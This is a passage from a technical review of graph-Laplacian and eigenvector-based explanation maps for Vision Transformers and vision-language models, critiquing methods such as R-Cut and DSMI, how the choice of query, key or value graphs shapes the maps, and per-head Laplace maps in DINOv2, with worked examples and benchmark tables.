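Niu and colleagues call the first five steps "Relationship Weighted Out", or R-Out, and the last three "Cut". The Cut steps closely follow TokenCut, with two differences that could cause trouble. First, TokenCut gives unlinked patches a tiny edge weight to keep the graph connected, while R-Cut's formula gives them zero. If this disconnects the graph, the second eigenvector is no longer unique. Second, R-Cut keeps the patches whose eigenvector values are above the mean, but an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and the description of this step includes no rule for choosing it. With the opposite sign, the method would keep the background. The implementation presumably has some rule, because R-Cut's scores would be hard to reach if the sign were left to chance.

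The method takes a lot of computation because every dimension needs its own pass through the network. One map takes 768 passes plus one for the original image, whereas the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that each explanation takes a long time and name speed as their next goal, but they give no timings.

The masks are needed because the patch vectors in step 1 have no effect on the prediction, though the paper doesn't explain this. These vectors come after the last attention step, too late to reach the CLS token, so the gradient of a class score with respect to them is zero. Darkening the image with masks avoids this problem because changes to the image do affect the output. But wₖ then measures the effect of a pattern of light and dark, so two dimensions with the same pattern get the same weight regardless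 of what they encode.

### How the weights change the cut

Multiplying all 768 dimensions by the same number would not change any cosine similarity. The weights therefore change the graph only when differences between them move the similarity of a pair of patches across the threshold of 0.05.

Take two patches with just two dimensions each, (1, 1) and (1, −1). After reweighting, their cosine similarity is

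(w₁² − w₂²) / (w₁² + w₂²).

This is zero when the weights are equal, so the patches have no edge between them. Weights of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.38, which is enough for an edge, but weights of 0.9 and 0.88 give only 0.02, which is not. So if most of the masks only dim the picture and barely change the prediction, the weights will be nearly equal and the cut will be almost the same as without weights. Niu and colleagues don't report how widely the weights vary.

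The weights also probably don't single out one class, because the formula compares the whole list of class probabilities and has no term for a chosen class. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. A mask that leaves only the dog visible might produce a probability of 1 for "dog", and a mask that leaves only the cat visible might produce a probability of 1 for "cat". Both masks then get a weight of 0.71, so the formula can't produce separate maps for the dog and the cat.

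The formula works better when the classifier is confident. If the original probabilities are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the same two masks get weights of 0.99 and 0.11, and the map will mostly concern the dog. But the weight is a poor measure of how much of the prediction survives. Suppose an ImageNet classifier is certain of "dog", and a mask cuts that probability to 0.1. The cosine similarity is still 0.96 if the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over the other 999 classes, but only 0.11 if it all goes to "cat".

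Niu and colleagues nevertheless show separate maps for a dog and a cat in one image, and for an elephant and a zebra in another. They also report different R-Cut scores for the predicted class and the true class. The program must therefore use the chosen class somewhere. It could, for example, replace the original probabilities in step 4 with a list that has a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. The weight would then be the masked image's probability for that class, divided by the length of its probability vector. Neither version of the paper includes such a step in the formula. Neither scores the two-animal maps, so the evidence that R-Cut separates classes is a few pictures.

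### Localisation on ImageNet

Niu and colleagues compared R-Cut with four other maps on the same ImageNet classifier. One was Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks and weights a layer's internal maps by the gradient of the class score. The researchers also ran each half of R-Cut alone. R-Out alone sums the reweighted dimensions of each patch and uses no graph. Cut alone builds the graph from the original patch vectors, so it uses no class information.

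The table gives the scores for the true class as percentages. For the IoU test, the researchers discarded the parts of each map below 0.2, drew a box around the rest and compared it with the marked box.

| Map | IoU of the boxes | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CLS attention | 46.37 | 59.21 |
| Attention rollout | 52.91 | 70.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.14 | 74.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.29 | 77.73 |
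| Cut alone | 52.46 | 77.11 |
| R-Out alone | 55.27 | 78.15 |
| R-Cut | 58.79 | 80.09 |

For the predicted class, R-Cut scored 57.50 and 77.11, while Chefer and colleagues' method scored 53.41 and 75.50.

The row for Cut alone is the most informative about eigenvectors because it uses the Fiedler vector without class information. Its boxes are only half a point worse than rollout's and six points better than raw attention's. Its highest point falls on the object much more often than rollout's does, and almost as often as with the method of Chefer and colleagues. For this classifier, the Fiedler vector can therefore locate an object roughly as well as the better attention maps can, but its boxes are no better than theirs.

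Adding the cut to R-Out raises the IoU by 3.5 points, and adding the class weights to the cut raises it by 6.3. R-Out alone is only one point ahead of the method of Chefer and colleagues, so most of R-Cut's lead over that method depends on the cut. Niu and colleagues use examples to explain why the combination helps. R-Out leaves gaps, such as the chest of a dog, because it doesn't account for how the patches relate to one another. Cut alone separates the brown top of a table from its black drawer. This plausibly explains how the maps look, but a gap in the middle of a dog doesn't change the box around it, so the better IoU must come from the outer edges or from background that the cut removes.

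A fixed threshold of 0.2 may also suit R-Cut better than the other methods. R-Cut has already set the background to zero, while a rollout map has faint values nearly everywhere. A few faint patches near the corner of an image are enough to stretch a box. Niu and colleagues did not try other thresholds for the other maps or apply their step 8 to a rollout map.

Niu and colleagues also report no trivial baseline, which matters on ImageNet because its objects fill much of the frame. In the ImageNet sample of Nishankar and colleagues, random points scored about 61% in the pointing game, so the boxes covered about 61% of the image on average. If each image has one box, a box drawn around the entire image would have a mean IoU of about 61 on that sample, higher than every score in the table. The comparison is rough because Niu and colleagues used different images, possibly with smaller objects.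 Object size also helps explain how Cut alone can reach 52 on a supervised classifier when TokenCut put fewer than 4% of its boxes in the right place on another one, because mean IoU gives partial credit to a box that is merely large. The two methods use different patch vectors, which could also matter.

### Some checks on the scores

The pointing-game formula in both versions of the paper counts a hit only if the classifier labelled the image correctly, but the reported scores can't follow that formula. In the preprint, Niu and colleagues removed the misclassified images, and the pointing score rose from 80.09 to 81.25. If those images had counted as misses, this small a rise would mean the classifier was right 98.6% of the time, which is far too high for a Vision Transformer of this size on ImageNet. The scores are more likely the share of images in which the highest point falls inside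 the box, regardless of whether the label was correct.

R-Cut's lead in the pointing game also depends on the threshold for drawing edges. R-Cut scored 79.33 with a threshold of zero and 80.09 with 0.05, the value the researchers adopted. With 0.15 it scored 77.92, barely ahead of the 77.73 for Chefer and colleagues' method, and with TokenCut's value of 0.2 it fell behind at 77.24. The researchers tested the thresholds only on the pointing game, so their effect on the box results is unknown.

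The IoU also rose from 58.79 to 61.01 when the researchers left out misclassified images. They list wrong predictions among the causes of inaccurate maps. In one example, the marked object is an instrument, but the map highlights a dog in the same picture. Dog is also an ImageNet category, and the network may well have used the dog to make its prediction. The map is wrong as localisation, but it could be right about what the classifier relied on, which a score based on marked boxes does not measure.

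### The masking tests

Niu and colleagues also ran both masking tests, but they describe the score as the average change in the classifier's confidence rather than the remaining accuracy. The score should therefore be high when the most relevant pixels are masked first and low when the least relevant are masked first.

| Map | Labelled "most relevant first" (higher is better) | Labelled "least relevant first" (lower is better) |
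|---|---|---|
| Raw CLS attention | 45.57 | 24.36 |
| Attention rollout | 53.31 | 21.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.23 | 26.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 53.47 | 16.91 |
| Cut alone | 54.37 | 19.86 |
| R-Out alone | 54.44 | 17.72 |
| R-Cut | 56.91 | 15.69 |

For raw attention, rollout and the relevance method, all six numbers in the *R-Cut* table are within one point of the remaining accuracy that Chefer and colleagues reported for the opposite test. The most likely explanation is that the table also shows remaining accuracy, with its two headings swapped. The methods rank the same either way, with R-Cut first in both columns.

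The exchanged reading makes better sense of the results for Cut alone. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, its map preserves slightly more accuracy than that of Chefer and colleagues (54.37 against 53.47). When the most relevant are removed first, accuracy falls less (to 19.86 against 16.91), which is the worse result in that test. A map that covers the whole object evenly should produce both results, because it keeps the object intact while the background is removed but is less good at picking out the few patches that matter most. Cut alone contains no information about the class, so its good result in the first column shows that a map can do well there by finding the object.

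With the class weights, R-Cut improves on Cut alone by 2.5 points in the first column and 4.2 in the second. This is the best evidence that the weights add information about the prediction. But R-Out scores 17.72 in the second column without using a graph, so the weights account for more of that improvement than the eigenvector does.

### Road scenes

The same researchers built a second test set, LRN, from 34,488 road images labelled with warnings such as "watch out for the pedestrian ahead right". The class weights matter much more on this set than on the first. Each warning depends on both the type of hazard and its position, so two pictures of the same pedestrian can belong to different classes.

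| Map | IoU of the boxes | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 32.55 | 41.78 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.00 | 52.33 |
| Cut alone | 35.33 | 73.88 |
| R-Out alone | 49.33 | 74.22 |
| R-Cut | 52.56 | 74.89 |

R-Cut's IoU is listed as 52.67 in the comparison of its parts, a negligible discrepancy. Cut alone scores 17 IoU points lower than the full method. A road scene contains several vehicles and people, and a graph of patches does not show which one the warning concerns. PANC needed labelled example patches to resolve the same ambiguity between people and dogs.

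The pointing scores are harder to explain, because Cut alone beats the class-specific method of Chefer and colleagues by more than 21 points even though it doesn't depend on the warning. Perhaps the hazards are usually the most distinct objects in these images, so the eigenvector peaks on them while its box includes much else. Niu and colleagues don't discuss this. They had developed R-Out in earlier work on this dataset, so LRN is a less independent test than ImageNet.

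### How DSMI adds gradients

DSMI (Deep Spectral Method for Interpretability) explains models that answer questions about pictures. Ambati, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Visual Semantic Alignment via Spectral Attribution*, applied it to two models, LXMERT and METER, without retraining them. Each model first encodes the picture and the question separately, then passes both through a series of fusion blocks, in which the image tokens and the words attend to each other. METER's image tokens are patches, while LXMERT's are regions found by an object detector. In LXMERT, objects are therefore largely separated before DSMI starts.

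Attention maps leave out the feed-forward and normalisation steps. Ambati and colleagues therefore build their graph from a fusion block's output token vectors, which include the effects of those steps. For the picture and the question separately, they take the dot product of every pair of token vectors, set negative values to zero, and compute the Fiedler vector v of the resulting graph.

In the paper's account, this vector marks the most informative parts of a picture and the most significant words of a question. The mathematics supports less than that. The vector separates groups of tokens with weak links between them, and neither group need be informative. Ambati and colleagues do recognise that the plain version ignores the answer, and they offer two others that use it. Let A_b be the self-attention weights in fusion block b, and let G_b be the gradient of the answer's score with respect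 to them. The three versions are:

- DSMI: the Fiedler vector v alone
- DSMI + Grad: Σ_b G_b v_b
- DSMI + Grad + Attn: Σ_b mean over heads (G_b ⊙ A_b) v_b

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method uses only one eigenvector from each block's graph, the Fiedler vector, and adds up the results from all the blocks.

The gradients solve the problem of the swapped rows, because swapping two answers in the output layer changes every G_b even though every v_b stays the same. The meaning of the product is less clear, since the algorithm writes it only as gradient times vector. If it is a matrix times a vector, token i gets the score Σⱼ Gᵢⱼvⱼ, which is high if the answer's output would rise when token i attends more to tokens with high Fiedler values. This score credits the token that receives information and may give no credit to the token that supplies it.

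The arbitrary sign is a bigger problem here than in a method with a single eigenvector. With one eigenvector, a wrong sign swaps object and background, which a person can see. In a sum over blocks, a wrong sign in one block makes its contribution subtract from the others. If two blocks contribute (0.6, −0.4) and (0.5, −0.3) to two tokens, the total is (1.1, −0.7), but flipping the sign of the second eigenvector changes the total to (0.1, −0.1). METER has six fusion blocks, so the same gradients and graphs can produce 32 different sums, not counting those that differ only in overall sign. The published algorithms have no step that makes the signs agree, although the code might.

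### DSMI's results

Ambati and colleagues tested the maps on 3,303 image-question pairs from VQA 2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs. They removed tokens in order of relevance and averaged the model's accuracy across the removal steps. The results for METER are as follows.

| Map | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) |
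|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 55.33 | 36.72 | 82.49 | 54.41 |
| Attention rollout | 59.96 | 44.32 | 82.17 | 49.93 |
| Relevance maps | 55.27 | 31.70 | 82.97 | 61.33 |
| DSMI | 60.07 | 45.14 | 79.47 | 48.05 |
| DSMI + Grad | 54.45 | 34.75 | 82.93 | 57.64 |
| DSMI + Grad + Attn | 55.45 | 40.37 | 82.45 | 52.38 |

"Relevance maps" refers to a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which they adapted to models with two kinds of input.

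On METER, the Fiedler vector alone does worse than both raw attention and rollout in every test. Adding gradients improves its scores by 3 to 10 points. DSMI + Grad has the best score when the most relevant image tokens are removed first, and scores about the same as relevance maps when the least relevant are removed first. On the question's words, it remains 3 to 4 points behind relevance maps.

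The Fiedler vector does better on LXMERT, where even the plain version beats rollout in all four tests and raw attention in three. Relevance maps still lead in all four. The image scores on LXMERT are close together, mostly because the model relies little on the picture. It answered 39.79% of the questions correctly with no image information, but only 4.52% without the question text. The text tests can therefore distinguish good maps from bad ones more clearly, and in those tests the best version of DSMI trails relevance maps by nearly three points.

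Ambati and colleagues did not test the gradients without the Fiedler vector, so the improvement from DSMI to DSMI + Grad might come entirely from the gradients. The nearest comparison on METER is an earlier method of Chefer and colleagues with its relevance propagation removed, which leaves attention and gradients but no eigenvector. It scored 55.26 and 82.96 on images, and 31.72 and 61.29 on text. DSMI + Grad + Attn also combines attention with gradients, and it is worse in all four tests, by about nine points in both text tests. The two methods also combine the blocks differently, so the eigenvector may not account for the whole gap, but these results provide no evidence that it helps.

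In one example picture, adding gradients changes which region the map highlights. METER correctly answers "dell" to a question about the picture. The plain DSMI map highlights the whole laptop, while DSMI + Grad highlights the place where the maker's name appears. The plain map would score better on a localisation test that took the laptop as its target, but the DSMI + Grad map is much closer to the likely source of the answer.

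The method also depends on how a model combines images and text. BLIP, another vision-language model, passes information from the image to the text but not back. Ambati and colleagues report that the image part therefore has no gradients, so DSMI can explain only the text. They could not get good results on ViLT or VisualBERT, which put image and text tokens through the same attention layers, and they note that other methods also seem to do poorly on these models.

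### Projecting scores onto eigenvectors

A more direct way to tie a prediction to a graph is to project class-specific scores onto the span of the graph's first few eigenvectors. Neither R-Cut nor DSMI does exactly this, but the projection shows in a few lines how the graph changes those scores.

In the five-patch graph, patches 1 and 2 show the object. Suppose a gradient method gives the patches scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), so that nearly all the evidence for the class is in patch 1. The first eigenvector is constant, and projecting the scores onto it gives their mean, 0.2, at every patch. The second is the Fiedler vector, (3, 3, −2, −2, −2). Its product with the scores is 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 3, and its squared length is 30, so the projection is one tenth of the vector, or (0.3, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Adding the two projections gives

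(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0).

The map now covers the whole object. If we keep every patch that scores at least half the maximum, the map's IoU with the object rises from 0.5 to 1. But the map no longer places the evidence where the gradient method found it. Suppose that masking a patch lowers the class score by exactly that patch's original score. Masking the top patch of the original map then lowers the class score by 0.9. In the new map the two patches are tied, so masking one of them at random lowers the class score by 0.5 on average.

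In this graph, the projection replaces each score with its group's average, so scores of (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) would produce the same map. If the model identified one breed of dog by the head in patch 1 and another by the coat in patch 2, their maps would be identical, even though each started from its own class score.

However, the projection keeps background evidence in the background. Scores of (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become (0, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so if a classifier recognised boats by the water, the map would still highlight the water. This is an advantage over cutting first and keeping only the side that looks like an object. The sign of the Fiedler vector doesn't matter, because the vector appears twice in the projection and a minus sign cancels.

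The lost detail is all in the next eigenvector, (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), and adding 0.4 times this vector restores the original scores exactly. Using more eigenvectors therefore recovers more of the original map but makes its regions less smooth. The graph alone cannot determine how many to use, because it does not encode whether the difference between patches 1 and 2 matters to the class.

The averaging comes from projecting across patches, but a projection can also work within each patch. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) projects gradients onto features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few learned features. This gives each patch a separate factor, which adjusts the attention map from TransMM, an existing class-specific method. Such a projection can discard some of the information in a patch's vector, but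 it doesn't move evidence from one patch to its neighbours.

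## Building the graph from queries, keys or values

The projection in the five-patch example used a predefined graph. To build the graph from a real Transformer, we must choose which of the network's internal vectors define the edges, and different choices can give very different eigenvectors for the same image.

A graph can link two patches if they have similar keys, similar queries or similar values, or if the query of one matches the key of the other. Only the last kind of graph describes attention itself, in which a patch receives more of another patch's value the better its query matches that patch's key.

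Most methods from 2022 built their graphs by comparing keys. In the supplement to *Deep Spectral Methods*, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues tested the alternatives with the small DINO model on VOC 2007, changing only which vectors they took from the last attention layer.

| Vectors compared | CorLoc |
|---|---|
| Keys | 61.6 |
| Values | 49.9 |
| Attention output | 37.3 |
| Queries | 33.1 |

With queries, the eigenvector does worse than the CLS attention baseline, which scored 45.8 on the same images. Keys scored 28.2 when taken from the fourth of the twelve layers, 50.5 from the eighth and 61.4 from the eleventh. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that keys do well because the network has to place them in a shared space for comparison with queries. But queries have to fit that same space, so this doesn't explain why queries do so badly.

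Rawlekar and colleagues found object structure in the similarities between queries, between keys and between values, in the middle layers as well as the last. Their method averages the three similarities for each head, groups heads with similar patterns, and keeps the group with the most last-layer heads. Building TokenCut's graph from these heads raised its CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 16.2 to 25.7 with DINOv2 and from 26.0 to 30.8 with DINOv3. When they selected heads using only one kind of vector, keys again did best and queries worst. All these scores are far below the 68.8 that TokenCut reached with the original DINO, so a method that works well with one model can work poorly with its successors.

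Other work treats the choice as a setting to tune. In *A Spitting Image* (2024), which uses tokens that follow irregular image regions instead of squares, TokenCut worked better with the final token vectors than with keys. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) both run LOST on keys, queries and values from each of the last four layers. The 2026 paper reports the best of these twelve options for each model.

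### One graph for every layer

Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*, avoid choosing a layer by using many at once. For a single image, they give each attention head its own graph, with weights

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d).

These are the attention weights before normalisation. Dividing each row by its sum, which is the node's degree, gives the attention matrix A = D⁻¹W. The normalised-cut equation (D − W)y = λDy then becomes

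Ay = (1 − λ)y,

so the eigenvectors with the smallest λ are those of the attention matrix with the largest eigenvalues.

A network has many such matrices, and in general they don't share their eigenvectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a compromise X, with one row per patch and a few columns, that makes

XᵀAX, averaged over all layers and heads,

as large as possible while keeping XᵀX = I. Where layers have grids of different sizes, they resize X to fit each one. They find X by gradient descent, with a penalty in place of the strict condition on XᵀX. Afterwards they rotate the columns to make them orthogonal, and k-means clustering of the rows divides the image into regions.

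For a single column x, xᵀAx equals xᵀAᵀx, so it makes no difference whether i attends to j or j to i, and the objective works with attention matrices that are not symmetric. In a Vision Transformer, where every layer has the same grid, averaging xᵀAx over the layers gives the same result as averaging the matrices first. The method then amounts to using a single graph on which a random walker picks a layer and a head at random before each step. Zhang and colleagues tried giving such an average to a standard normalised-cut method, but the matrix was often too ill-conditioned to solve. Gradient descent avoids this problem but takes about 40 seconds per image for the small DINO model.

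They tested the regions on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC. They gave each region the labeled category it overlapped most and reported the mean IoU as a percentage.

| Model | Attention from all layers | Normalised cut on final features | k-means on final features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| CLIP | 78 | 45 | 57 |
| MAE | 74 | 62 | 48 |

The normalised cut's score on DINO fell from 73 to 58 when the graph was built from last-layer attention instead of the final features. The network and images were the same, so the change of graph caused the drop. The scoring is generous because it uses the true labels to name the regions, so it tests only where the boundaries lie. On DINO's final features, plain k-means scores as well as the cut.

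### Layout from queries and keys, identity from values

These regions match objects well even though they come from queries and keys, which encode layout according to the paper's main finding. An object in a photograph usually occupies one connected area, so grouping by place and grouping by kind can produce nearly the same regions.

To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues built graphs that span many images. A car on the left of one street scene can then link to a car on the right of another scene, or to a building on the left of that scene. They used seven attention blocks from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. They built one graph by comparing queries with keys and the other by comparing values with values.

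The full graph would be far too large, since even 160 images with 1,024 positions each have about 27 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore work on batches of 160 images. For each position, they keep only the ten strongest links within its image and the ten strongest to other images. They take a few gradient steps to improve X on each batch. Each image keeps its own rows of X, and the links across images give each column the same meaning throughout the dataset.

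On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the query-key eigenvectors divide buildings, cars, trees and people into left and right groups. On COCO, they separate ground, subject and background, and then the upper and lower parts of objects. The early value eigenvectors separate broad categories such as trees, ground and sky, and later ones pick out people, animals and vehicles wherever they appear.

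Four tests put numbers on the difference.

| Test | Query-key graph | Value graph |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, 27 categories, mean IoU (higher is better) | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Cityscapes, 27 categories, mean IoU (higher is better) | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Squared error in predicting position (lower is better) | 19.5 | 43.1 |
| Categories split into left and right, mean IoU (higher is better) | 10.1 | 5.1 |

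In the segmentation tests, k-means sorts all positions in the dataset into 27 clusters, which the researchers then match to the 27 marked categories. The value graph scores 25.4 on COCO-Stuff, close to the 26.8 of STEGO, a method that trains an extra network on DINO features, and well above the 8.9 of Deep Spectral Methods. The evidence from Cityscapes is weaker, because the value graph's lead there shrinks to 11.4 against 9.7 when each cluster has to match a different category. On COCO-Stuff, the lead remains wide under the same rule, at 23.2 against 10.9.

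The position test fits a linear regression from the eigenvector values to coordinates on a 32 by 32 grid. The error is about 4.4 cells for the query-key graph and 6.6 for the value graph. Predicting position from the true category labels alone gives an error of 72.0, or about 8.5 cells. The value graph therefore keeps a fair amount of positional information, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as removing spatial information. DINO's final features predict position best, with an error of 3.2, or about 1.8 cells, yet score only 6.0 in the left-right test. This suggests that features can encode a patch's position even when patches don't group mainly by position.

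The evidence for the split between layout and identity comes from one model, Stable Diffusion, which generates images instead of classifying them, so these maps have no class decision to explain. Zhang and colleagues also did not build a dataset-wide graph that compares keys with keys, so their finding doesn't conflict with the success of key graphs at finding objects in DINO. Suppose every patch of a dog has the key (1, 0) and the query (0, 1), and every patch of grass has the reverse. The dog's patches share a key, so a key graph separates the dog from the grass. But each dog patch attends most to grass, and each grass patch attends most to the dog. The heaviest edges of the query-key graph therefore cross the dog's outline, and the graph's Fiedler vector will not follow that outline. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that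 this kind of attention can be useful because dissimilar patches supply context.

### Content and position within the attention score

Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, measured more directly what queries and keys exchange. They write the vector of each patch in a given layer as a sum of three parts:

a = m + p + c.

Here m is the average vector over all images and positions. The positional part p is the average vector at a given grid position, minus m. The content part c is the remainder, which differs from image to image. Linear classifiers could not predict a patch's position from c better than chance.

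The attention score before the softmax is, up to scaling, aᵢᵀMaⱼ, where the matrix M combines the head's query and key maps. Replacing aᵢ and aⱼ with the sums of their three parts gives nine terms. The term cᵢᵀMcⱼ compares content with content, pᵢᵀMpⱼ compares position with position, and cᵢᵀMpⱼ and pᵢᵀMcⱼ compare content with position. A singular value decomposition splits M into channels, each with a query direction, a key direction and a strength. For each channel, Doshi and colleagues calculated what share of the score's energy (a sum of squares) comes from each kind of term.

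They applied this to a supervised Vision Transformer and to DINOv2, using 5,000 ImageNet images. In both models, content-content and content-position terms make up most of the energy, especially in the deeper layers. DINOv2 has more energy in the terms that mix content and position. Individual heads and channels specialise, and some are almost purely positional, with patterns that run from left to right or top to bottom.

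This complicates the idea that queries and keys form a "where" pathway. If they mainly directed information by location, the position-position terms should dominate, but they don't in these two classifier-style backbones. Zhang and colleagues' eigenvectors could still follow layout in such a model. Positional links are the same in every image while content links vary, so a fairly small positional term might shape the leading eigenvectors of a graph built over a whole dataset. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the two sets of results could equally differ because the models do. Doshi and colleagues did not analyse value vectors or build a Laplacian, so their work provides no evidence on whether values form a "what" pathway.

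### How position enters the vectors

The choice between queries, keys and values depends partly on how a model encodes position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared two designs. In models with absolute encodings, such as the original Vision Transformer, the queries, keys and values all come from patch vectors that already include the position embedding. In a supervised model of this type, they found about 20 features that together act like row and column coordinates. Moving these features between patches, with the image unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points across the models they tested.

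Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys in every layer instead of adding position to the patch vectors. The rotation angles depend on the patch's row and column, so the score between two patches depends on the offset between them. Values are not rotated, and position reaches them only through attention in earlier layers. The edge weights of a query-key graph from a rotary model such as DINOv3 therefore depend on the patches' relative positions. A key graph from the same model can depend on whether one reads the keys before or after the rotation.

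Graphs meant to map content can also encode position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) ran DINOv2 on 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction. Some output channels rose steadily across the grid whatever the image showed, and a linear regression on all the channels predicted position with an R² of about 0.8 or more. DINOv3 and MAE had the same problem, while DeiT and CLIP had much less of it. This fits Doshi and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 preserves the two-dimensional grid through all its layers, whereas the supervised model flattens it towards a line by the fifth layer.

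If an image's patches look much alike, such features make each patch most similar to its neighbours. The Fiedler vector of a rectangular grid with equal links between neighbours rises smoothly from one end of the longer side to the other. Splitting it at zero cuts the image in half, which can be mistaken for structure in the picture. A simple way to check for this effect is to compute the map for a plain grey image. Any structure in that map comes from position because, as *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) points out, only the positional encoding can guide the interactions between identical patches.

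### Two correct maps of one image

A picture of two dogs on grass might be reduced to four patches: left dog, right dog, left grass and right grass. In a graph that groups patches by kind, one edge of weight 1 joins the two dogs, another joins the two grass patches, and all other edges have weight 0.1. The Fiedler vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4, and separates dogs from grass. In a graph that groups patches by place, the edges of weight 1 instead join left dog to left grass and right dog to right grass, and all others still have weight 0.1. The Fiedler vector is then (1, −1, 1, −1), with the same eigenvalue, and separates left from right.

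Both vectors are exact solutions, and their correlation is zero. Mixing the graphs doesn't produce a map that combines the two vectors. With equal shares, both vectors have an eigenvalue of 1.3, so any combination of them is a valid Fiedler vector. With 51% of the first graph and 49% of the second, the Fiedler vector separates dogs from grass, and with the shares reversed it separates left from right.

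The first map would be the same even if the classifier had relied on the grass to label this picture "dog", although that map looks like a good explanation and the second looks like a mistake. To interpret a Laplacian map, a reader needs to know which vectors define the edges, which layers and heads they come from, how the method made the weights symmetric and non-negative, and why the graph was chosen. Choosing the graph whose maps best match marked objects is sensible for object discovery, but for attribution it assumes that the model relied on the object.

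## Laplace maps of single attention heads

*Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) computes a Laplace map for every attention head in two DINOv2 models, a small one with 72 heads and a base one with 144. Mapping every head is one way to avoid choosing a graph because its results look good. The maps are meant to show what individual heads do and which ones the model can do without, so they don't use a class score.

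### From an attention matrix to a colour image

The models divide each image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. For one image and one head, the method has five steps.

1. Take the attention matrix after the softmax and delete the row and column of the CLS token. Call the remaining 256 by 256 matrix A.
2. Average it with its transpose, W = ½(A + Aᵀ), so that the weights are the same in both directions.
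3. Form the unnormalised Laplacian, L = D − W.
4. Compute the eigenvectors with the second-, third- and fourth-smallest eigenvalues. The first of these is the Fiedler vector.
5. Rescale each eigenvector to run from 0 to 1, and use the three as the red, green and blue values of each patch.

Patches of similar colour have similar values in all three eigenvectors. The particular colours have no meaning, because the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of the Fiedler vector changes a red value of 0.9 to 0.1, so two heads that divide an image identically can produce maps in different colours.

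Averaging in step 2 discards the direction of attention. If patch i attends to patch j with weight 0.09 and j attends to i with weight 0.01, the edge between them has weight 0.05, and it would be the same if the two weights were swapped. A patch that collects information from many others can therefore look the same as one that supplies information to many others.

Deleting the CLS column after the softmax also discards each patch's attention to CLS. The rows no longer sum to one, so a patch that gave 90% of its attention to CLS has only 10% left. A patch's attention to itself cancels in L. A patch that attends mostly to CLS or to itself, and receives little attention from other patches, therefore ends up with almost no edge weight. Deleting the CLS row removes what the head passes directly to the CLS token.

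### Stripes, shapes and spikes

In layers 1 to 4 (counting from zero), some maps consist of smooth horizontal or vertical stripes. Książek and colleagues call the heads that produce them convolutional and count six in the small model and nine in the base model. In a map with horizontal stripes, the patches in each row have about the same value. Heavy edges make the values of the patches they connect more similar, so heads with horizontal stripes presumably link patches more strongly along rows than along columns. The stripes follow the patch grid rather than the image content, much like the purely positional heads that Doshi and colleagues found.

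Maps from later layers follow the image content. Some separate the foreground from the background, and others trace an object's shape or divide it into parts. Several pairs of heads, such as heads 1 and 3 of layer 4 in the base model, give nearly identical maps. Książek and colleagues show these patterns only in example images and did not score the maps against marked objects, so it is unknown whether the maps localise objects better or worse than raw attention.

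A third type of map is almost a single colour, except for one or a few patches with extreme values. Książek and colleagues call the heads that produce such maps "router" heads and hypothesise that the extreme patches are hubs through which the head gathers and passes on context.

To identify these heads, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins for each colour channel and take the centre of the fullest bin as that channel's mode. A map passes if, in every channel, at least 96% of the patches (246 of 256) lie within 0.1 of the mode. A head counts as a router if its map passes on at least 75% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

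Eleven heads in the small model and 17 in the base model meet this standard, most of them in the first two layers. Some later heads also meet it consistently.

| Model | Head | Images on which the map passes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Layer 7, head 3 | 86% |
| Small | Layer 9, head 4 | 88% |
| Base | Layer 7, head 7 | 98% |
| Base | Layer 9, head 11 | 88% |
| Base | Layer 10, head 10 | 94% |
| Base | Layer 11, head 9 | 83% |

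The rule depends heavily on the rescaling, because one extreme patch can squeeze all the others into a narrow band. Książek and colleagues tested this by replacing the values of the most extreme patches with the average of the rest. Replacing one patch made about half of the router heads fail the rule, and replacing eight made almost all of them fail. The outline of the object then often appeared in the remaining values. They did not recompute the eigenvectors or change the network, so the outline was already in the map, at a contrast too low to see.

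### A sixth patch with weak edges

A patch does not have to be a hub to produce a spike. Take the five-patch graph from the first section, in which the Fiedler vector separates a two-patch object from the background with eigenvalue 0.5. Add a sixth patch and join it to each of the others with an edge of weight h. Two of the eigenvectors are now:

- (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 5), with eigenvalue 6h, which isolates the sixth patch
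- (3, 3, −2, −2, −2, 0), with eigenvalue 0.5 + h, which separates the object from the background

The Fiedler vector is whichever has the smaller eigenvalue.

| Edge weight h | Eigenvalue of the spike | Eigenvalue of the object | Fiedler vector |
|---|---|---|---|
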